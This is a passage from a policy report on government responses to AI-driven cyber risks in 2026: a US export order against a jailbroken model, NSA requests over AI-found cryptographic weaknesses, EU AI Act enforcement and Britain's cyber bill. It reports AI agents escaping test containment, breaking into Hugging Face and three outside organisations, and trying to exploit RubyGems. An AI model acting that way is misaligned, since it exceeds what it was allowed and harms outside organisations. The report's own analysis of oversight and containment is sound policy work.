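By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. It might score higher on the last, since asking a model to fix code takes little ingenuity. A scale like this would give officials a standard to cite when they intervene, though a government would be unwise to let the companies set the threshold.

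### A power to block releases by law

Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to block a model. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken much the same position in an essay days earlier, where he called for outside experts to assess the risk first and for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. When the order ended, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

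Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is suspicious of such requests and has said that AI companies are trying to frighten the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out. A broad licensing system could do that, because large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and tests. But a power to block only models that outside experts find unacceptably dangerous would mainly affect the largest developers, including Anthropic. Ferguson's worry is therefore a good reason to write the law narrowly, but not to go without one.

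### Does using a model count as an export?

Lutnick's authority for the order is doubtful. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought its reach depended on what the government was controlling.

The clearest candidate is the model's weights, its trained parameters. These are a technology in the ordinary sense, and sending them to China would be an export. But Fable 5's weights never leave the servers that run it, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to fix the jailbreak.

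The government could instead try to control what the model writes. Export law covers information needed to develop or use certain restricted items, and instructions for a cyber attack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's essay points out that Lutnick did not use this approach. His letter put the licence requirement on the models and did not identify any dangerous outputs.

The order looks weakest on access itself. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau advised companies that this kind of remote software use was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

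The best reply is that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this, which is called distillation. But the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original code. If that possibility does not make access to compiled software a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to Fable 5 one.

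The Biden administration had written a rule putting some model weights on the control list. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, the department had no published AI rule, so it used one written for military intelligence.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

On 30 September another agency, the FTC, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the safety of their products, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Leading developers had signed the White House's voluntary safety commitment only the day before. The FTC was using its long-standing power to investigate business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, which usually means things like misleading advertising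 or hidden charges.

By mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that each company received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them.

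With both marketing material and incident records, the commission could compare what a developer told its customers about safety with what the developer knew. The commission can compel a company to hand over documents, whereas AISI and CAISI have to ask for them. It could therefore become the first American agency to see a full internal record of the summer's incidents.

Consumer law is still an odd fit for national-scale cyber risk. A hospital that loses its systems to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer whose model the attacker used. An inquiry that begins after an incident will also do little to prevent the next one, unless fear of an inquiry changes how companies behave. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. This disclosure suggests that Anthropic takes the commission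 seriously, though it is not a forecast, since companies list even unlikely risks when they sell shares.

### What the speed cost

The export order took Fable 5 offline within hours of the letter, three days after the model went on sale. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's control over access served as a chokepoint here, at least for a complete shutdown. A similar order could not have shut down an open-weight model.

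Those hours may have been very valuable if Sacks was right about the jailbreak. But if Anthropic was right, the government took a widely used product away for nearly three weeks to stop people doing something they could do with models from Anthropic's competitors. The order gave outsiders no good way to tell who was right. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Other developers would need those answers to avoid a similar order.

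The members also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation with other agencies and the public notice that the 2018 law requires when the government identifies an emerging technology. In July Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. An ordinary application for an export licence also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so a company's request to sell a machine abroad can get more scrutiny than the decision to shut down Fable 5 did.

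Anthropic contested the order mainly by negotiating with the department that had issued it. The company was preparing to go public and needed its best product back, so it had strong reasons to settle quickly, whether or not the order was lawful. A customer went to court, and the order ended a week later. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but a legally doubtful order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it.

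The order still has influence, though it is no longer in force. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward for the voluntary review, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That knowledge may well make developers more likely to take part.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary blocking power. Such a power would keep the order's speed and remove much of its unfairness if officials had to give written technical reasons and the restriction expired after a few weeks unless they renewed it. But Lutnick could have limited the damage without Congress by including in his first letter the exemption he gave on 26 June for trusted defenders and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

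## Government requests for restraint over code-breaking discoveries

The American government handled a discovery by AI developers much more quietly than it had Fable 5. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government privately, and the NSA reportedly asked them to pause the research.

### Why one weakness can matter everywhere

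Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to prove where it came from. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and a city's electricity grid among the things cryptography protects.

When someone opens a bank's website, their device and the bank use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key over a network that strangers can watch. Public-key cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to reverse. Nobody has proved that these calculations can't be reversed quickly. The privacy of messaging and web browsing therefore depends on mathematical assumptions that Pimpale (2026) calls shaky in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

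A software flaw usually affects one product, but a mathematical shortcut for breaking a cryptographic method would affect every product that uses the method, however well it is written. Most public-key cryptography on the web uses one of two methods, RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Banks, government departments and private messaging services can all depend on the same one.

Replacing an encryption method takes years. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, covers changes to software, hardware, communication protocols and the code built into devices. The NSA warns that some equipment may be impossible to update after purchase, so its owners would have to replace it. It also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a ministry changes its encryption in 2028, the new method will not protect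 a message that somebody copied in 2026.

Governments had already started replacing these methods with post-quantum cryptography, because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break them. CyberScoop reported that American agencies were due to formally retire RSA by 2030.

### Anthropic's published lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results about lattices, the many-dimensional grids on which several of the new post-quantum standards are based. The most prominent was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems these standards rely on for their security.

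Anthropic had shown the work to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. They belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The panel published its assessment the same day as the papers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards. It needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

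The result still matters because it suggests that if engineers enlarged these lattices in a particular way, protection against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The current standards instead gain strength by adding more blocks of a fixed size. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind the standards use. Other results in the same papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

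CIRG recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It also suggested combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so one failure would not expose everything. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Britain's NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

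### The findings that stayed secret

Two days after Anthropic's papers came out, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected methods, and many people assumed the warning was about the lattice papers.

The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared up part of the confusion. He told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid, but would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of it from its American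 partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

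The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei reported a similar request from the Trump administration and said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

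The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since officials could ask for a pause in one narrow kind of research without thinking of it as slowing AI. But the government has published no request, so outsiders can't check what it asked for or how firmly.

### What the developers agreed to do

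OpenAI and Anthropic gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had found the weaknesses separately and reported them promptly. They also said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

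They announced several restrictions but no pause:

- they had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
- they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries;
- they were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They also defended testing what their models can do in cryptography before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This suggests they intend to continue at least some of the research. Limiting access to the findings partly meets the NSA's reported wish for a small team, so they may have accepted part of the request and declined the rest.

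The new safeguards could also hinder legitimate work. A cryptographer checking a bank's system asks many of the same questions as someone trying to break it. Commercial models had already refused to help Hugging Face's defenders in July.

### Advice to switch faster

The NSA said there was no immediate threat, but it told operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. When a replacement takes years, organisations have to begin well before the old method fails.

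The warning also built on earlier policy. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up the switch to quantum-resistant encryption, and the NSA already had a 1 January deadline for national security systems. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster switch on the day of the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 rather than in several years.

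The British government responded more calmly. Burnham's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), but the NCSC kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said such deadlines "aren't optional", but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

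Whitehouse also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. That is reassuring for people who use large online services and update their devices automatically, but it is a weaker guide to the safety of older equipment in a hospital or water company, which may carry little traffic and be much harder to replace.

NIST said it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older methods, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). If Britain keeps its 2030 target while the United States brings its own forward, international companies will probably have to meet the American date.

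### Why this differs from reporting a software flaw

Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw in private and give the maker time to write a patch before they publish. Anthropic handled the lattice papers in a fairly similar way, with two weeks of expert review before full publication. The private reports to the American government also resemble this practice, but only to a limited extent.

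| | Flaw in one product | Weakness in widely used cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The product's maker, then its users | Standards bodies, many makers and all their users |
| Time needed | Often weeks or months | Years |
| Effect of a fix on stolen data | Usually none, but the theft has to come before the fix | None, and attackers can copy data now to read later |
| When details become public | Customarily after 90 days | No announced date |

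Secrecy is easier to justify for a code-breaking discovery than for an ordinary software flaw. Users have to wait for a patch to fix an ordinary flaw, but the replacement for older cryptography already exists, and an organisation can switch to the new standards without knowing which old method is weak.

However, no organisation can replace everything at once, so it would help to know what to replace first. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken some mathematical assumptions or break them completely, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Without that information, people spread rumours that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Soghoian fears that a rushed switch would cost more than a planned one and take important systems down.

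The secrecy was also incomplete. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators to remove specific encryption methods, including some widely used by websites. At least one respected cryptography engineer used that list to guess at the discovery. His guess may be wrong, but a capable foreign intelligence service can study the same list, while a small business is unlikely to learn much from it.

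It also matters who hears first, because a software maker normally wants to fix its product, whereas the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian points out that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, and it warned people sooner than even the companies expected. But the public still has to trust an agency that could benefit from leaving other weaknesses in place.

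### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people can trust a method only after experts have tried hard to break it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also doubts that governments can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of laboratories. If American researchers stop, others can still find the same weaknesses, and defenders will know less about what needs replacing. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

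The best case for restraint is that a rival might steal a discovery sooner than it could make one itself. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and build on it. Continuing the research could then help an adversary, even if the researchers meant only to defend. Goldwasser's argument that others will make the same discoveries does not fully answer this concern, because even a few months' delay would give organisations more time to switch.

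How much a pause would help depends on how far ahead the American companies are. If their lead in mathematics is similar to the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured over open-weight models in cyber capability, a pause might protect Anthropic and OpenAI until they finish their own switch, which they plan to do by mid-2027. That protection would end long before the end of 2030, the date other organisations are working towards. A long pause would therefore leave most of those organisations exposed to the same discoveries made elsewhere, with less warning.

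Keeping the technique secret while the research continues is easier to defend. CIRG urged developers to report where their attacks succeeded, which systems resisted, and how much effort they had put into attacking each one. Developers could give this information to a trusted panel, which could publish how urgently each kind of system needs replacing without explaining how to attack it. CIRG's review of the lattice papers shows that outside experts can do such work quickly, although the secret findings would need tighter security.

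### From requests to restrictions

Officials may go beyond asking for restraint. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Encryption warning* (2026). The restrictions could require government security clearances for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's Sam Altman said such research would need "a new level of closeness" between companies and government, and accepted that this was the government's decision.

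VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", but praises the handling of the encryption findings as smart and proactive. That praise seems fair for the early private reports and the public warning, but less so for restrictions that outsiders cannot examine, especially when the pre-release review is officially voluntary.

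Requiring clearances would at least replace an informal request with a rule that companies could read and challenge. But American clearances normally go only to citizens, so a broad requirement could exclude many of the developers' mathematicians from the research, much as the June export order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff.

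## The European Union's legal duties on developers

The American government improvised much of its response, using private requests and an export rule meant for military intelligence, but the European Union already had a law for AI developers. Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had to wait another year for full powers to investigate and fine them, and Claude Mythos Preview arrived during that year. Until it had those powers, the Commission planned to rely on warnings from independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*.

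### Which models face the strictest duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Every developer of such a model must produce some documentation. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their unusual capabilities could seriously harm public health, safety, security or society, and that the harm could spread through the many products built on them.

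The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold. Its developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that the model was an exception.

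Computing power is a crude guide to hacking ability. A threshold based on it catches the frontier models but could miss a smaller one trained specifically to write exploits. The European Commission can also designate such a model individually. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission has also recruited a panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert its AI Office to risks it has missed. CMS saw little doubt that Mythos Preview would qualify.

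### What the developer has to do

Article 55 of the Act gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the buildings and machines that house it, against attack.

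None of these mentions hacking by the model or loss of control. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention "offensive cyber capabilities" and unintended problems of control. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so the detail comes mainly from a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it is obeying the Act, while one that refuses has to show this some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta declined.

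The code requires signatories to assess four risks for every systemic-risk model, and two are relevant to this report. "Cyber offence" is the risk that a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks easier, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically. "Loss of control" is the risk that people can no longer direct, change or shut down a model. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, adds safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. CMS notes that a signatory may put the model on the EU market only if it decides that the risk is acceptable.

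The code's weak point is that each developer decides for itself what counts as "acceptable" risk. The developer must report its reasoning to the AI Office, which can challenge it, but no EU body approves the model before it goes on sale. Two companies could test equally capable models, reach different conclusions and both comply with the code.

The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and checking independently that the controls work. The people who do these jobs need enough staff, money, information and computing power. This bears directly on the summer's accidents, because when a team switches off a model's safeguards for a test, somebody should be responsible for containing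 the model and somebody else for checking that the containment works.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The reporting duty applies only to a "serious incident", which the Act defines to cover deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes a few datasets does not clearly fit any of these categories. The code is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

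OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that the company had not filed a report about two other cases. In one, OpenAI's agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. In the other, outside security researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

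If OpenAI is right about RubyGems, it may not have had to report anything. But the Commission could not have judged that if the researchers had not published. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets "serious" fairly narrowly, and acknowledges that the Act is not entirely clear about which incidents qualify. This uncertainty gives developers an obvious reason to treat borderline incidents as not reportable.

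Even the Hugging Face case may not set much of a precedent. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the incident but that the duty may not cover future ones. Herbosch advises the Commission on the law as a member of its scientific panel. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) also treat the incident as evidence that information-sharing rules need to improve.

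### What the Commission can do to enforce the Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had a range of powers, most of which it can use before opening a formal case. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

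| Power | What the Commission can demand | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Documents and answers about a model | The request must have a stated purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation | Access to the model for its own testers or outside experts | Existing information is not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Corrective measures | Safeguards, restricted sale, withdrawal or recall | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
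| Interim measures | Keeping a model off the market before a case opens | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must first get a chance to answer the findings |

The Commission's power to evaluate models goes well beyond what Britain's AISI can insist on. It can ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't see what the testers are trying. Outside experts must be independent, and the Commission has to check their contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months.

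Interim measures are the closest European equivalent to the American export order of June, because both can take a model off sale quickly. But the Commission would need evidence that the developer had apparently broken the AI Act, such as a missing risk assessment or an inadequate safeguard. It could not impose interim measures merely because a model had become worryingly good at hacking.

A fine takes longer because the Commission first sends the developer its preliminary findings, gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and lets it see the documents behind the case, with some protection for other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine, though steps in its investigation restart that period.

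A developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year could be fined up to €600 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. For a start-up with turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal when turnover is €500 million. The Commission can set a fine below the maximum, and has to take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

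A company that can raise tens of billions of euros could survive a €600 million fine. It would probably worry more about losing European customers, so the power to restrict sales is the stronger threat.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name. The Commission asked how they stopped "humans or AI" from stealing a model, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they watched for misuse after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

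In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified two of the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiries concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. One of the office's questions was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

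On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That was still the position on 6 December. Bloomberg's sources said officials had also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

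Stanciuc places the requests to the two companies in October, but Virkkunen was already describing requests in August. The Commission may have sent general questions first and more pointed ones later. Either way, the Commission has moved slowly compared with the pace of the incidents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and more than four months later the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case.

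OpenAI could also argue that a fine would punish it retroactively, because the break-in happened in July, when its duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after 2 August, or a misleading answer to one of its questions.

### Is a test that escapes still research?

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development until the developer puts the model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and in October legal experts questioned whether the Act could apply to them. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype it ran in July.

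Such an exemption makes sense because developers have to test for dangerous capabilities to find them, and the Act itself requires adversarial testing. If every experiment on an unfinished model triggered the full set of duties, companies might test less or do it elsewhere.

But the same article adds a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Agents that break into another company's production database have plainly reached the real world. The Commission's difficulty is that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. That seems to describe a trial the company intended to run in the real world, whereas OpenAI planned a closed test and failed to contain it.

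The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, also reads the Act as imposing some duties during development, but thinks internal tools that a company never intends to sell remain largely outside it.

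That distinction could matter a great deal, because OpenAI ran more than one model in the July test. It had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If European customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol when it took part, the exemption for models not yet on the market is hard to apply to it. The Commission therefore seems to have a reasonable case over Sol but a doubtful one over the more capable prototype, which had not been released. It may need to establish what each model did.

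*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper on the exemption, warns that researchers who publish their models and code on sites like GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. A university group could therefore take on legal duties by sharing a modest model, while a large company avoids them by keeping its strongest model in-house. If the courts accept the companies' reading, the Act will apply least to the models that caused this summer's worst accident.

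### Why the Act gave Europe little access to Mythos Preview

Politico reported that European officials had little part in the early discussions about Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI, by contrast, tested the model without any legal powers. The Commission could not impose fines at the time, which partly explains the Europeans' limited role. Anthropic had also not put the model on general sale, and the law firm CMS thought the company could probably rely on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing if necessary. CMS found it unclear whether the Act would apply if Europeans could not use the model but somebody used it to hack computers in Europe.

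The exemption looks less secure for Project Glasswing than CMS suggests. Partners were using the model on real software that millions of people depend on, and Anthropic planned to charge them once their credits ran out. The Act counts supplying a model for commercial use in the EU as making it available on the market, even for free. All the named launch partners were American, so the question may not have mattered in April. It mattered more in June, when Anthropic extended the project to organisations in more than 15 countries.

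The Commission could perhaps have designated Mythos Preview as a systemic-risk model without testing it. CMS doubted that this would achieve much and expected the Commission to be cautious. That seems right, because Europe's defenders needed time to work with the model that month, and a designation would have produced correspondence with Anthropic's lawyers instead.

### What has changed, and what the Act cannot compel

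The Commission's AI Office could now demand access to a model like Mythos Preview if Anthropic sold it in Europe, and fine the company for refusing. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The AI Office has been asking experts how to carry out "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. This suggests that the office is still building the skills to use its new power to demand access.

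The Commission has also worked on cyber defence outside the Act. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* states that a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model can produce an exploit in minutes or hours for the price of the computing. Virkkunen said the Commission had responded by talking to member states, developers and industry. The Act does not replace this kind of engagement, which Britain also uses.

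The Act cannot make a company offer its model in Europe. A developer that stays out of the European market avoids most of the duties, and European defenders then go without the model while attackers elsewhere may still get it. Stricter enforcement could make this worse if it leads developers to release their best cyber models in Europe later, or not at all.

The AI Office can use its power to evaluate a model only to check whether the developer is obeying the law and to assess how dangerous the model is. It cannot use that power to lend the model to a Spanish hospital or a Polish power company to search their software for flaws. The Act also does not require a developer to tell Europe's cyber agencies about flaws its model has found in other people's products. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with the Act and still choose Glasswing's partners as it did in April.

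European law also leaves a gap in early access, because the Commission's right to examine a model is clearest once the model is on the market. If the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the Commission, as it did with AISI in September, a developer that had not yet started selling its model in the EU could comply without obviously breaking European law.

Under the Act's most drastic remedy, a recall, the Commission could make the developer of an open-weight model take down its official copy, but could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The American export order has the same limit.

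## Britain's cyber bill and the organisations that use AI agents

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill starts by regulating the organisations that supply water, electricity, health care and computing, while the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that make models. The British government introduced the bill in November 2025, months before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and proposed a clause on AI only in October 2026.

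### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026, no report had appeared that the bill had received royal assent, the last step in becoming law. It had passed the Commons on 16 June, and a Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers debated the AI clause on 26 October.

The government proposed two of the bill's most far-reaching powers after MPs had finished their detailed work on it. One, proposed in August, would let ministers ban suppliers, and the other is the AI clause. The Commons must approve anything the Lords add, but MPs usually get a single short debate on these additions. Smith (2026) complained in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the AI clause was getting too little democratic scrutiny. The criticism seems fair for a power this broad,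 even if the government had good reason to hurry after the summer's incidents.

After royal assent, the bill's measures will come into force in phases, as ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* explains. The AI clause needs further regulations before it binds anyone, and its duties can't realistically apply before 2027.

### Which organisations it covers

The bill updates 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure, online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. It adds data centres above a certain size and "large load controllers", companies that manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. It also adds large and medium managed service providers, which run IT or security for other organisations. A minister told the Lords that these providers are attractive to attackers because they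 have deep access to their customers' systems (Westminster Brief).

Travers Smith notes that the rules apply to a foreign company that provides one of the newly covered services in Britain, even if it has no base there. Twelve regulators share responsibility for the rules, each covering its own sector or kind of service.

The bill does not cover many businesses that an AI-assisted attack could badly harm. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, but the bill does not count making cars as an essential service. It does not count selling food as one either, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to MPs in July to explain why.

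A covered organisation has to take proportionate measures to manage risks to the computer systems its service depends on. It also has to report serious incidents. Under the bill as introduced, it must send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of learning about an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. The most serious breaches of the rules can bring a fine of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

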